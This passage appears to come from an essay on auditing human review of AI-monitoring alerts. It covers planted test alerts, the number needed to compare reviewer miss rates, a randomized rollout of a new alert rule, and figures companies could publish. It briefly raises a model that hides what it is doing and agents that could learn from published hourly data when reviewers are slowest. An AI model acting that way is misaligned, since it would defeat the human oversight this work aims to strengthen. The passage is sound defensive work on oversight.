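Staff could build similar test alerts from past incidents, with the names and times changed. Some should look alarming but be harmless, because otherwise a reviewer who stopped every job would get a perfect score. The software also has to intercept the reviewer's decision, so that a "stop" on a test alert doesn't halt real work.

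Small tests reveal little. If a desk misses 10% of serious alerts, it will still catch all of 20 planted ones about 12% of the time. A desk that misses 5% will do so about 36% of the time, so a perfect score hardly distinguishes them. To compare two groups of reviewers whose miss rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of serious planted alerts that each group needs is roughly:

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

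The 7.84 reflects two conventional choices: a 5% chance of finding a difference that doesn't exist and an 80% chance of finding one that does. For miss rates of 10% and 5%:

7.84 × (0.09 + 0.0475) / 0.0025 ≈ 430

| Miss rates to tell apart | Serious planted alerts per group |
|---|---|
| 20% and 5% | About 70 |
| 10% and 5% | About 430 |
| 7% and 5% | About 2,200 |

Comparing day and night reviewers would therefore take about 860 alerts. At five a day, split evenly between day and night, that would take nearly six months, and at five minutes each, about 72 hours of reading. Testing weekend reviewers would take longer, because five a day gives only ten each weekend. The company would need 43 weekends to reach 430, unless it planted more alerts at weekends. Checking one desk against a fixed limit takes fewer alerts, and about 185 would usually show that a desk missing 10% was over a 5% limit.

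These numbers are minimums. If one tired reviewer is responsible for most of the misses, the alerts aren't independent and the company needs more alerts.

Planted alerts can also make reviewers seem better than they normally are. In the hypothetical queue of 109 alerts a day, nine are real, and adding five serious ones raises the serious share from 8% to about 12%. Reviewers may read more carefully when they find something more often. Planted alerts also cover only the problems their writers thought of, so a good score is weak evidence that reviewers would catch a model that hides what it is doing.

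### Rolling out a rule in random order

A company could test whether a remedy works by copying the design of the SCREEN trial. Suppose it has 12 research teams and wants to test a rule that assigns each alert a named owner, a deadline and a backup. All the teams follow the old rule for the first month. The company then switches three teams a month to the new rule, in random order, until all of them have it.

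During the months of the rollout, the company can compare teams that have switched to the new rule with teams that haven't. A better monitor or a worrying news story would affect both groups, so the company is less likely to mistake its effect for that of the rule. Every team eventually gets the new rule, so it is easier to persuade managers to accept this trial than one that leaves out half the teams.

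In SCREEN, nurses acknowledged warnings for 12% of flagged patients in the group that wasn't supposed to see them, probably because patients moved between wards and wards switched groups during the study. An on-call engineer who covers four teams would similarly carry new habits between them, so teams that share a rota should switch together. The company should also choose its method of analysis beforehand, as the Saudi researchers did, because a result that depends on adjustment is easy to influence.

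With only twelve teams, one unusual team could distort the result. Planting the same alerts in every team's queue would help, because the measure would not depend on how risky each team's work is. Following the same schedule at several companies would give a firmer answer than following it at one.

### Figures worth publishing

OpenAI's technical report doesn't give the share of alerts that met the company's time limits, either overall or by hour and weekday. A short set of figures, published every quarter, would let outsiders see how well human review works:

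- the number of alerts at each severity that reached a person, and the share with a recorded decision and reason by the deadline, by hour and weekday
- the median time from alert to decision, and the time within which staff decided nine in ten
- the number of serious planted alerts and the share that reviewers missed
- the share of audited dismissals that the auditor would have decided differently
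- the number of default stops, and how many proved needless

Companies should give counts beside the percentages, because "100% on time" could refer to only three alerts. The one good reason to withhold some figures is that agents with internet access could read them too, and could learn from an hourly table when reviewers are slowest. A company could publish the hourly figures several months late, or give them to an outside auditor and publish only totals for office hours, nights and weekends.
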